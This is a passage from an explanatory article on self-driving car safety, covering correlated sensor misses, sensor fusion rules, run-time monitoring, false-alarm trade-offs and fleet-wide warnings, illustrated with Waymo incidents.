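If each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians and the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian 0.25% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 1.7%, nearly seven times as often. Misses can be correlated because the same parked car blocks both sensors, or because both networks had too few children in their training data. Tests of each sensor alone can't measure this correlation, so developers have to test both on the same encounters.

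Performance also depends on the rule for combining the sensors. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian, it misses fewer people but also brakes for false alarms from both sensors. If it brakes only when both detect one, it misses 9.75% of pedestrians when the sensors' misses are independent, almost twice as many as with one sensor. ISO lists sensor fusion rules as a possible source of hazards.

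Fusion also can't correct mistakes made after detection. In the towed-truck collisions, better measurements of the pickup's position would have helped only if the prediction software had used them to predict the pickup's motion correctly.

### What run-time monitoring adds

A run-time monitor checks the system while the car is driving. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, a program rejects images that are too dark, too noisy, or marked by signs of camera damage, and a rejected image can put the car into a safe state. Other monitors check whether the car has left its operating conditions, for example because night has fallen.

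These checks look for bad images or unsuitable conditions, so a sharp picture of a towed pickup would pass them. A monitor that relied on the network's own confidence could also fail, because Alcorn and colleagues found many poses that networks misclassified with high confidence.

A monitor could instead compare the software's predictions with what happens next. If the software predicts that a truck will leave the lane and the truck is still there half a second later, the car can slow down. This might have worked in Phoenix, where the pickup stayed at an odd angle, but Waymo hasn't said whether its cars had such a check or whether there was enough time for one to work.

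False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. At 30 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of one frame in 10,000 means about 11 false alarms per hour. Responding only to problems that last half a second would remove many of them, but a car at 60 km/h travels more than 8 metres in that time.

A car must also respond correctly to the hazards it detects. The cars in the May 2026 recall could detect a flooded lane and slow down but fail to stop. After the construction-zone incidents, Waymo changed its software so that cars slow down when they detect that they may be in such a zone, and expanded the help that remote staff can give. The automatic slowdown still depends on recognising the zone, and difficulty recognising zones was one of the original problems.

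Monitoring can also cover a whole fleet, so that when one car fails, the system warns the others. In December 2023, a warning sent after the first Waymo car hit the pickup could have kept the second car away from it, but only if the warning had arrived within a few minutes.
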